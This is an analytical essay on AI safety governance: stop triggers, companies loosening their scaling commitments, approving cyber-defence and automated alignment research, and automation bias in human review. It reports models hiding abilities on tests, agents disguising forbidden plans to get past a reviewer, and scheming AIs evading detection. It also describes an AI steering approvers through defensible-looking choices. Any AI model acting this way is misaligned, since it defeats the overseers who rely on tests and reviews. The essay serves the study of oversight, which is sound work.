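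It took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a finding. If AI progress were ten times faster, that period would contain more than eight months of progress at today's pace. OpenAI acted before it was certain, pausing internal work on Astra that fell short of its new controls. But a written trigger should work even if a company is unwilling to be cautious.

A rule that treats a threshold as crossed whenever staff "cannot rule out" that a model has reached it would be too strict, since staff can hardly ever rule anything out completely. It would be better to state a probability. If wrongly continuing does 20 times as much harm as wrongly stopping, it makes sense to stop once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 5 per cent. Two evaluators may give different probabilities for the same model, so the rule must also specify whose estimate counts. If both state a number, they at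 least have to explain why one thinks 2 per cent and the other 20.

The Critical level had another problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. The company had only promised to halt until it worked them out. Halting is a good default, but it means doing the difficult part of the planning during the emergency. A company that has already tested its safeguards can end the halt much sooner.

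### Models that recognise tests

All these triggers depend on a model showing what it can do. Pistillo and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned, including one called Hacker-Opus.

That result concerns how models behave rather than what they can do. But a model that recognises a test of its abilities could also do badly on purpose, and then the trigger would not fire. If a model showed only half of its real ability on the test, the trigger would have to be set half as high. With a 30-day response and continuous measurement, the trigger would then be 42 per cent of the danger level at today's pace of progress and 9 per cent at ten times that pace. Nobody knows what fraction to use, because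 a model that hides its abilities well looks the same as a weak one.

Anthropic recommends that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers should consider whether AI has manipulated the key evidence. Checking this takes time and independent data, and a fast takeoff makes both scarce. Evaluators can compare a model's test results with its performance in ordinary work, where it has less reason to think it is being tested. If the model does far better at work than on the test, the developer should judge its capabilities by the work and treat the test as broken.

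### Rewriting the commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the strongest trigger in its policy, a promise to stop training. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. The new policy allows more flexible responses.

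Anthropic gave three reasons. The evidence about thresholds was too ambiguous to convince outsiders, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. As an example of the last, it cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

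These reasons rested on the argument that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. The argument is plausible, but any developer can use it, including one that simply wants to continue. It also assumes that the company that continues will stay more careful than its rivals, even though competition has just led it to weaken a rule.

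OpenAI had made a similar change earlier, in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that under the revised framework, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. If several companies have such a clause, the least careful one can free the others from their promises by releasing such a model first.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he credits the company for announcing the change beforehand but argues that it made future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for if-then commitments in a 2024 essay, advocated the new policy at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky now thinks the strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

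Mowshowitz is right about the damage to trust. A company that agrees to stop at a threshold if its rival does too must trust the rival to keep the agreement when that becomes hard. But a promise that Anthropic expected to break would have been worse, because others would have relied on it until it failed.

### Fixed rules and judgement

The case for fixed rules is strongest when people are tired, hurried or under financial pressure. Outsiders can also check compliance with a fixed rule more easily than with a policy that only requires a company to make a strong argument. Anthropic's experience supports using fixed rules, since its most specific requirements were the ones that produced working safeguards.

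The case for judgement is that people who write a rule can't foresee what the next model will be like. Anthropic has found that a list of specific controls for future models is too rigid, and now asks what argument a developer should make. A company that had promised in 2023 to stop at a certain score might have halted over a test that turned out to measure nothing dangerous, or continued past a real danger that the test left out. The message board at OpenAI in May 2026 would probably not have matched any trigger written beforehand, and someone had to notice that it was important.

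A company can combine rules with judgment. Rules suit the first response, where speed matters and a mistake does little harm. A company can decide now that a certain test result, or a test that has run out, suspends a run for three days. Staff then use that time to judge what the result means, and the rule determines what happens if they can't agree. A three-day suspension would have been manageable in June, and would have given OpenAI's leaders a chance to hear about the message board.

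The stop also needs a rule for how it can be revised. Anthropic must get board approval and consult the trust before changing its policy, but it can publish the new version as late as the day it takes effect. The company could therefore loosen a threshold on the day a model crossed it. A notice period would prevent this. Changes that make a trigger stricter could apply immediately, while changes that weaken it would apply only after, say, 60 days, and never to a model already in training. A company could still correct a bad rule, but only before it knew which model would benefit.

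## Approving protective uses of AI

Most trigger conditions specify when to stop, but people also have to decide when to go ahead with a protective use, such as letting an AI system search hospital software for flaws. A board could not spend weeks on every request during a fast takeoff, so it has to know which requests deserve that much time.

### Sorting the uses

The most important properties of a request are how much of the damage from a mistake people could undo, how many people or systems the request would affect, and how easily someone can check the AI's work before relying on it.

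| Use | Can people undo a mistake? | Reach | Can people check the work? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching an organisation's own code for flaws | Yes, the search changes nothing | One organisation | Yes, by reproducing the flaw | Clear in advance |
| Training a small research model to deceive less | Yes, by deleting the model | One laboratory | Partly, with tests | Clear in advance |
| Patching a live hospital system | Mostly, apart from harm during an outage | One hospital's patients | Partly, on a copy | Clear in advance if the owner agrees and can restore the old version |
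| Giving outside defenders a model with fewer safeguards | They can withdraw access, but not what users have learned | Hundreds of organisations | Poorly, since users may hide their aims | Fresh decision for each new model |
| Using an AI-designed method to train the next main model | Only until others rely on that model | All its users | Poorly | Fresh decision |
| Disabling a rival's data centres | No | Other countries | Hardly at all | Fresh decision by a government |

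People can easily overestimate how reversible a use is. Searching code for flaws doesn't alter the code, but if somebody steals the resulting list, the owner can't undo the leak. A use can also affect more people after approval than it did at first. A method that researchers tried on a small model affects nobody outside the laboratory until a colleague uses it on a product.

### Clearing a class of uses in advance

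Decision-makers can approve a class of uses before any request arrives. For hospital software, they might let staff use AI to search any code whose owner has asked for it, as long as the AI works on a copy disconnected from the live system and a named person receives the results. The approval would expire after, say, 90 days.

Staff would need a new decision for anything outside that description, such as a system whose owner hasn't agreed. They would also need one for a more capable model, because the older model may only have found flaws, while the new one can turn them into working attacks.

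Reviewers can approve a class of protective uses before an emergency, when a week's delay does little harm. But they can only examine what the cases have in common. If one hospital runs its ventilators on the same network as its appointment system, someone still has to notice that during the emergency.

### When to stop reviewing

For requests that need a new decision, reviewers should stop once another day of review would prevent less expected harm than the delay would cause. Expected harm is the chance of an error multiplied by the damage it would do.

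Suppose an AI's plan for patching a hospital network has a 10 per cent chance of containing a harmful error. As reviewers find and fix problems, that chance shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 per cent, each day. An error would cost 100 units of harm, and each day of delay costs 0.2 units, because an attacker might get in first. The expected harm from acting immediately is 10 units. The first day of review removes 0.95 of a unit, the sixteenth removes 0.21 and the seventeenth 0.19. Review should therefore last about 16 days. In general,

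*days of review = (1/k) × ln(k × p × L / c)*

where p is the initial chance of an error, k is the rate at which review reduces it, L is the cost of an error and c is the cost of a day's delay. If k × p × L is smaller than c, even the first day isn't worth it.

| Case | Cost of an error | Cost of a day's delay | Days of review | Chance of error left | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
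| Original example | 100 | 0.2 | 16 | 2% | 5.2 |
| Delay costs ten times more | 100 | 2 | 0 | 10% | 10 |
| Delay and error both cost ten times more | 1,000 | 2 | 16 | 2% | 52 |
| Delay costs ten times more, but review is ten times faster | 100 | 2 | 1.6 | 2% | 5.2 |
| Review can't find half of the errors | 100 | 0.2 | 9 | 7% | 8.8 |

When each day of delay causes a loss of 2 units, the rule is to act at once. If the daily loss stays at 2 units but an error would cause a loss of 1,000, the rule again gives a delay of 16 days, because only the ratio of the two losses matters.

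The last row shows a limit of the rule. If review can't find half of the errors, the plan is more dangerous, yet the rule gives a shorter review because reviewers have less to gain. Reviewers can use the rule to decide when to stop looking, but they still have to compare the remaining danger with the good the plan would do. If 7 units of expected harm remain and the patch would prevent only 5, they should refuse it.

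The inputs are guesses, but a company can estimate p from the share of past proposals that turned out to be faulty, and k from how quickly reviewers found the faults. If an estimate of L or c is wrong by a factor of two, the answer changes by about a week.

### Why speed squeezes out review

In the example, each doubling of the daily harm from delay removes about seven days of review. At five times the original harm, no time for review is left. Faster AI progress could raise the harm that much, because attackers' abilities would also improve more each day. People applying the rule correctly might then approve a plan without reading it, even though the plan's chance of error was still 10 per cent.

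Reviewers can avoid this by working faster. If AI tools let them find errors ten times as quickly, 1.6 days of review would leave the same 2 per cent chance of error as 16 days do now. They might also check a plan while other work continues. In cyber defence, as Chan and colleagues point out, attacks and countermeasures could both happen as fast as AI systems can act, but people still have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Checking a vaccine's design for a week causes no delay if the factory needs that week to prepare.

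Requests may also arrive together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that hard-to-reverse decisions will come in rapid succession. If a team divides its attention equally among five plans like the one in the example, k falls from 0.1 to 0.02 for each, and under the rule none of them would be reviewed. The team would do better to review the most dangerous plan properly, but the other four would still go through unreviewed. Clearing routine uses in advance helps partly because it keeps them out of this queue. Slowing development would also make delay less harmful, as a later section explains.

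### False claims of urgency

Someone who wants approval can exploit the rule by exaggerating the harm from waiting. In the original example, if reviewers believe a developer's false claim that delay causes 1 unit of harm a day instead of 0.2, the recommended review drops from 16 days to none, and the expected harm nearly doubles, from 5.2 to 10 units.

But reviewers can't protect themselves by ignoring every such claim. If each day of delay really causes a loss of 2 units and they review for 16 days anyway, the total loss is 34 units, compared with 10 for acting at once. With these numbers, wrongly dismissing an urgent request is worse than believing a false claim of urgency.

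It is often worth spending a day checking a developer's claim about the harm from delay. Suppose the developer says that each day of delay causes 2 units of harm, and reviewers could find out within a day whether the true figure is 0.2. If the claim is true, the extra day causes about 1 unit of harm, after allowing for the errors that reviewers catch in the meantime. If it is false, checking avoids almost 5 units. The check is worthwhile if the chance that the claim is false is more than about 18 per cent.

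A developer seeking urgent approval for a protective use of AI should have to say who would cause the harm, how soon, and what would change if approval took one more day. Someone with no stake in the approval should estimate how much harm a delay would cause, and the company should keep that estimate and later compare it with what happened. If a team has repeatedly claimed emergencies that could have waited, its next claim should get less benefit of the doubt.

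### Cyber models for defenders

In 2026 two companies had to make such decisions about AI models that were unusually good at hacking. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026), more than 40 organisations received access, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because attackers could have used it too.

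Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions before with help from an earlier Claude model.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. The model estimated that 6,202 of the flaws it found were high or critical in severity. People had carefully assessed 1,752 of these, and about nine in ten were real, but only 62 per cent were as severe as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them.

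That was partly because maintainers had not had long to respond and because some fix flaws without announcing it. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. If AI progress were ten times faster than it is today, those two weeks would bring nearly five months of progress at today's pace. Anthropic had another 827 confirmed flaws that it hadn't yet reported.

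If maintainers already have a backlog of reports they can't handle, waiting a week before the next scan does little harm, while an attacker could steal any unpatched flaw on the list. Delay does more harm when organisations search their own code. Companies using Claude Security, a product based on a generally available model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. People should therefore approve searches and patches separately, and speed up whichever is holding back the other.

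The programme grew slowly by the standards of a fast takeoff. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations on 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, following several weeks of work with partners and the US government. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would probably need access to the most advanced tools, compared with the roughly 200 that had it.

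OpenAI took the same approach. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber* (Çelebi, 2026) reported that the company aimed to get its own cyber model to "critical cyber defenders" within days. In August, OpenAI expanded its Daybreak programme and divided it into two tiers, which resemble classes of use cleared in advance (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, OpenAI, 2026). The Blue tier gives approved defenders general models with fewer restrictions, for work such as finding flaws and testing patches. The Red tier offers specialised models for riskier work, such as proving that an attacker could exploit a flaw.

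The tiers differ greatly in what they allow. On OpenAI's test of advanced hacking requests, its general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2 per cent with Blue access, while the new GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent with Red access. OpenAI checks users' identities, monitors their accounts and restricts what they may use the models for, but it only encourages them to turn on a mode in which a reviewing system can block an agent's dangerous actions. After the attack on Hugging Face, it would make sense to require that mode for Red access.

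OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August, when it was already focused on a more dangerous model, Astra. It had announced only days earlier that it was delaying Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High but not Critical in hacking ability and left the detailed report on the model for later. It justified moving quickly by saying that defenders had a "narrowing window to prepare". OpenAI had a commercial interest in claiming urgency, but Anthropic's forecast gives the claim some support, and Anthropic had kept its own model from the public.

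The companies didn't disclose in their updates who approved these releases or how long the reviews took, so outsiders can't tell whether or how either company weighed the risks of delay against the risks of error. Under the rules described earlier, each company's chief executive probably had to make the decision, jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer in Anthropic's case.

Daybreak's reach is also hard to judge. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reports partnerships with 16 large security vendors, and TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* explains that approved partners can build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their own products. OpenAI then depends partly on those companies to know who is using those capabilities.

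Restricted release still looks like a reasonable choice for both companies. Defenders got a head start, and the companies could have withdrawn access if something had gone wrong. But the evidence comes mostly from the companies, and the number of flaws found doesn't show how many attacks the programmes prevented.

### Automated research on known failures

Using AI for alignment research raises a different problem, because people may not be able to tell whether the result is right. An experiment puts hardly anyone outside the company at immediate risk. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best recent evidence. The project, which involved Anthropic staff, had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery of users and giving in to requests designed to get round safeguards.

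Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. An agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the model on three to five tests. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

*share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)*

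A model that went from 60 to 80 per cent would have closed half the gap to 100 per cent. The program combined the test results with a geometric mean, which drops to zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving the model on one test and neglecting the others. It also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost all cases, they also reduced the fault when another AI system tried to provoke it in conversation. When agents had only one test to optimise for, the improvement did not carry over to other situations. A company that approves such work in advance should therefore require several different tests and keep at least one hidden from the agents.

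Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. For all seven faults that people worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so a company can afford many attempts.

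In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults, close to the 72 per cent scored by the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the score on that audit, which makes the result weaker evidence. Nobody has tested whether the gains would last through extensive further training.

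A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most often an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. But the agents, the reviewer that approved their code and the judge that confirmed the cheating all ran on the same model, so they might share blind spots, and the true rate could be higher.

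### Errors that review does not find

Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI systems doing alignment research could convince people that a dangerous system was safe, even if they weren't trying to deceive anyone. The paper is concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One example is deciding how much an honesty test reveals about a system that will have far more power once people use it. Another is combining many studies into one estimate of danger.

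Suppose ten papers all suggest that the next AI system is safe, and each has a one in five chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if they all depend on one theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory has a one in ten chance of being wrong in a way that invalidates them all, the chance is at least one in ten. Ten papers by copies of the same AI are especially likely to share a mistake.

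People make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the AI's errors to be harder to find. Training rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones the judges miss. Some will also differ from the mistakes people make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under study that it is being tested.

In most sciences, experiments eventually expose wrong ideas. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a wrong idea this way, because the experiment that exposes it could be the release of a dangerous system.

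The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues cite the argument, and it is partly why they chose faults that existing tests can measure. Their results support approving that kind of research in advance, but they don't show that an AI can judge whether its successor is safe, which is where Bowkis and colleagues expect the worst errors. Under the stopping rule, these count as errors that review can't find, so extra days would not help much. A company would need a different kind of evidence, such as results from people using methods that the AI had no part in designing.

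Chen and colleagues also worry that safety research could fall behind capability research, where feedback is easier to get. A fault that appears only when an agent works for days takes days to test, however clever the researcher is.

### Handing over the research

How far a company should automate safety work depends on the kind of work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith separates research by how people judge it. Some research, like the experiments by Chen and colleagues, aims to improve a number. Some resembles ordinary science, in which people test ideas against data. Conceptual research is the hardest to judge because, as in philosophy, people can do little except think about the argument. He would automate the more testable work first and use it to develop better ways of checking the rest.

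Carlsmith also considers evidence about whoever did the work. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi because few people could invent one. The same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would prove nothing. Similarly, a convincing safety case becomes weaker evidence of safety as the AI that wrote it gets better at writing convincing ones, unless people have other evidence that the AI is trying to be honest.

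People can automate research without giving up control of it. In Carlsmith's account, AI could do all the research while people evaluate it as it comes out and step in only when they see a problem. The next section discusses whether they would really be judging it. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the further step where people no longer contribute anything to the safety or quality of the work.

In 2025, in the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, the safety researcher Joshua Clymer argued that people could trust an AI with the remaining research if it isn't seriously faking its good behaviour, looks very competent and safe to them, and seems able to stay that way without people involved as well as it would with them. He expects the first condition to be the hardest.

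Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, objected that people can't train an AI to give good advice on alignment if they can't tell good advice from bad. He said such training would teach the AI to exploit flaws in their judgement. Clymer agreed that training an AI to repeat researchers' present opinions would fail. He proposed training it to change its mind in response to evidence, as the most reasonable people do, and then letting it work for a long time.

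Another critic asked what developers would do if they caught the AI scheming. If they trained it until the warning signs disappeared, they might have removed the scheming or just taught the AI to hide it. Clymer suggested training against one detection tool and using another to check whether the training had worked. This is a sensible experiment, but it helps only if the AI can't fool both tools in the same way.

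A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that companies can judge capability research by results such as revenue and try again after a failure, but must judge alignment research by human opinion and may get only one attempt. Carlsmith largely shares this worry but still thinks people should try to automate alignment research, because otherwise human researchers, who are slow and scarce, would have to keep up with automated capability research.

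The disagreement is mainly about whether an AI that does well on work people can check will also do well on work they can't. Nobody has shown that it will, so a hand-off should still require a new decision at the highest level. Clymer's conditions would also take time to establish, perhaps more than a fast takeoff would allow.

### Drastic action

Disabling a rival's data centres is the extreme case, because people could neither undo it nor check beforehand that it was necessary. The stopping rule helps little here. In the example, a tenfold increase in the harm from an error adds 23 days of review, but only if reviewers keep finding errors at the same rate. If 1 per cent of such plans have a fault that no review can find, and an error does 100,000 units of harm, then longer review cannot reduce the expected harm below 1,000 units per plan.

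Someone proposing an attack can also claim that delay would be catastrophic. If reviewers accept that an error and a day's delay would each do a thousand times more harm than with the hospital patch, the rule still gives 16 days. That result depends on the ratio of two enormous harms, and nobody has good evidence for the size of either.

The pressure to move quickly may still be real. Chan and colleagues warn that a country expecting a rival to gain a decisive military advantage from an intelligence explosion might attack first, or threaten to. Its leaders could sincerely believe they had only days to act, and the rival's leaders could believe the same once they noticed the preparations.

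Decision-makers should refuse drastic action by default and look for a smaller step that addresses the same danger. A company that thinks a competitor is about to lose control of its AI can warn the competitor, give its evidence to governments and strengthen its own defences within a day, and it can apologise if the warning is wrong. A government considering force should first have people outside the company examine the evidence without help from the AI that raised the alarm. If there isn't time for that, a limited, reversible measure, such as cutting a network connection, is better than an irreversible one.

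## Keeping human approval from becoming a formality

A person who has to approve a plan for patching a hospital network may get the plan, the evidence for it and the list of alternatives from an AI system. If she has an hour and no other way to judge the plan, she may sign it. The company can then truthfully say that a human approved the plan, although the AI in effect made the choice.

Economists have studied this problem in ordinary firms. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. A manager can always overrule a subordinate, but she usually won't if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

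In their model, the manager works out which option is best with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. If the manager knows the best option, she picks it. Otherwise she accepts what an informed subordinate proposes. The subordinate's share of the decisions is therefore

*real authority of the subordinate = (1 − E) × e*

Suppose the manager can work out the best option for 60 per cent of proposals, and an AI system in the subordinate's place can do so for 90 per cent. The AI makes the decision when it can work out the best option and the manager can't, which is 36 per cent of the time. If proposals arrive so fast that the manager can work out only 10 per cent of them, the AI's share rises to 81 per cent, although nobody has changed the rules. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority, and a fast takeoff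 would bring both.

In this model, a manager can sensibly accept a proposal unread if her interests and the proposer's mostly agree, because she gains from a better-informed choice. But one purpose of overseeing an AI system is to find out whether its interests agree with the manager's, so she can't justify approving its plans unread by assuming that they do.

### Why people stop checking

Reviewers at AI companies already have far more material than they can read, and their colleagues are waiting for them to finish. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reports that sessions with its Claude models spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person to respond. Time spent on careful review therefore holds up work that a machine could have continued. Anthropic has also admitted that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

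Even people with enough time tend to check less when a machine is checking too. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that flagged events that needed attention but sometimes missed ones that the instruments clearly showed. Students with the aid responded to 59 per cent of the events it missed, compared with 97 per cent for students without it.

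People also follow wrong advice. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always say that they didn't know. When the researchers showed them deliberately wrong AI suggestions, far fewer people said they didn't know. Accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly.

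Those participants were not specialists, but expertise gives only limited protection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read breast scans alongside an AI's suggested classification. Very experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure dropped from 80 to 20 per cent. The Transmitter reports an older study of 50 breast-scan readers, in which the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used an automated tool. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that automated help can make even very good reviewers worse.

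Experts may also fail to notice the influence. In another experiment that The Transmitter describes, researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The agents' valuations followed the false prices as closely as students' did. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, while the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

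Over a longer period, reviewers may lose the skill they need. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about factory automation in 1983. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a randomised experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin on developers who were learning a new programming library. The developers who used AI understood the library less well afterwards and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not significantly faster on average. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues also found that leading open-source AI projects now produce more code with fewer human review comments per line. Comments per line are only a rough measure of attention, because automated checks may have made many trivial comments unnecessary.

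### An experiment with professional analysts

Most research on automation bias uses tasks with a right answer. Decisions about AI often have several defensible answers, and an approver's own judgement matters most in those cases. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the usual assumption is that an agent does the work while the expert still makes the important decisions. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

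Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates causes from coincidences, received the records of a fictional farm cooperative. The cooperative had subsidised a voluntary advice service for farmers, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The board considered the service worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent. Each analyst worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had to deliver an estimate and a recommendation.

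The analysis required four choices, each between two reasonable options. One was whether to calculate the effect for all the cooperative's farms or only for those that had signed up. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the participants did not know this. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the agent had to argue for its option without distorting the data, and to concede if the evidence contradicted it.

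Participants chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. Without any influence from the agent, the figure would have been about 50 per cent, because the coin would have matched their own preference half the time. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports rates for the separate choices, from 81 per cent for which farms to include to 92 per cent for how to measure productivity. Participants who had taken a side before the agent made its case switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6 per cent of the time when it agreed.

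The agent's influence on the final recommendation was weaker. When it favoured extending the service, 54 per cent of participants recommended extending it, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured ending it. In the main analysis, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069). By then, participants had their own number to compare with the board's threshold, but that number depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

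Listing the decisions that humans must make may not be enough to keep humans in control of them. A company may require people to make the final decision about a new model, but if AI chooses which tests to run, how to score them and which results to leave out, those choices may largely determine what the people decide.

The participants remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent at all. The agent had influenced those who considered the recommendation their own about as much as it had influenced the others. So asking approvers whether they made up their own minds would reveal little about the agent's influence.

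### What the 86 per cent means

TecnoAndroid fairly objects that following a sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's independence. Both options in the trial were defensible, and Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether participants were persuaded or simply went along. They had also made the agents' preferences stronger than usual to measure the effect. Pistillo and colleagues cite the 86 per cent as a reason to doubt human approval. They are right that whoever prepares the options has great influence, but the trial doesn't show that experts would accept a plan with a serious flaw.

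An AI system with bad aims might be able to pursue them by making only defensible proposals. If each of the many small choices in a safety assessment has two reasonable answers, the system could always argue for the one that makes its successor look safer, and reviewers would find nothing wrong with any single choice.

The trial provides little evidence on whether the agents improved the work, because the eleven analysts who worked without AI chose to do so and had less experience on average. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with an agent, and six of the eleven made serious errors of method, compared with three of the fifty who used an agent. The agents may well have prevented errors while making the analysts' judgements less independent, so an organisation that banned agents to protect its staff's independence might get worse decisions.

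### Approvals in daily work

Outside the laboratory, people often still have the final say but use it less often. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports on a team that trained an AI model for research and then studied its own records of 769 tasks and 56 participants. People made 93.4 per cent of the choices on goals or scope. Over four weeks, though, the average number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5, so each instruction covered about 2.6 times as much work. Agents often proposed the methods, and people chose among the proposals. Aghion and Tirole would probably say that the people kept their formal authority, but we can't tell from the records how often they would have thought of something else themselves.

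Anthropic found a similar division of labour in its Claude Code data, where people decide what to build and the agent decides how. In the farm trial, decisions about how to do the work largely determined what was done.

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's requests. An earlier Anthropic study found that experienced users let the agent run without asking in more than 40 per cent of sessions, about twice the share for new users. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that some had switched from approving every step to watching for trouble.

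A company can't tell from a 93 per cent approval rate whether its reviewers are rubber-stamping. If 93 per cent of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will have the same approval rate as one who approves 93 per cent of requests at random. To tell them apart, the company needs to know what its reviewers do with the harmful requests.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

The simplest remedy is for reviewers to write down their own judgement before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who had to replace an ingredient in a meal with a healthier one, helped by a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One version made people choose first and then showed them the advice. Another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and a third showed it only if they asked. People relied on wrong advice less with these versions than when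 they were given explanations, but they still sometimes followed it. They also liked the most effective versions least, so busy reviewers might look for ways round them.

In the farm trial, most participants who had taken a side gave it up when the agent disagreed, so writing down a first judgement may not stop reviewers from deferring to the AI. But the record is still useful. A reviewer may have a good reason to change her mind, and the record lets a colleague ask what it was. If she changed her mind after eight of her last ten disagreements with the AI and can't say why, the company has reason to suspect that her approvals are a formality. She can write down a provisional decision and two reasons in five minutes. She does need some material that the AI hasn't summarised for her, such as raw test results, or her first judgement will already depend on the AI.

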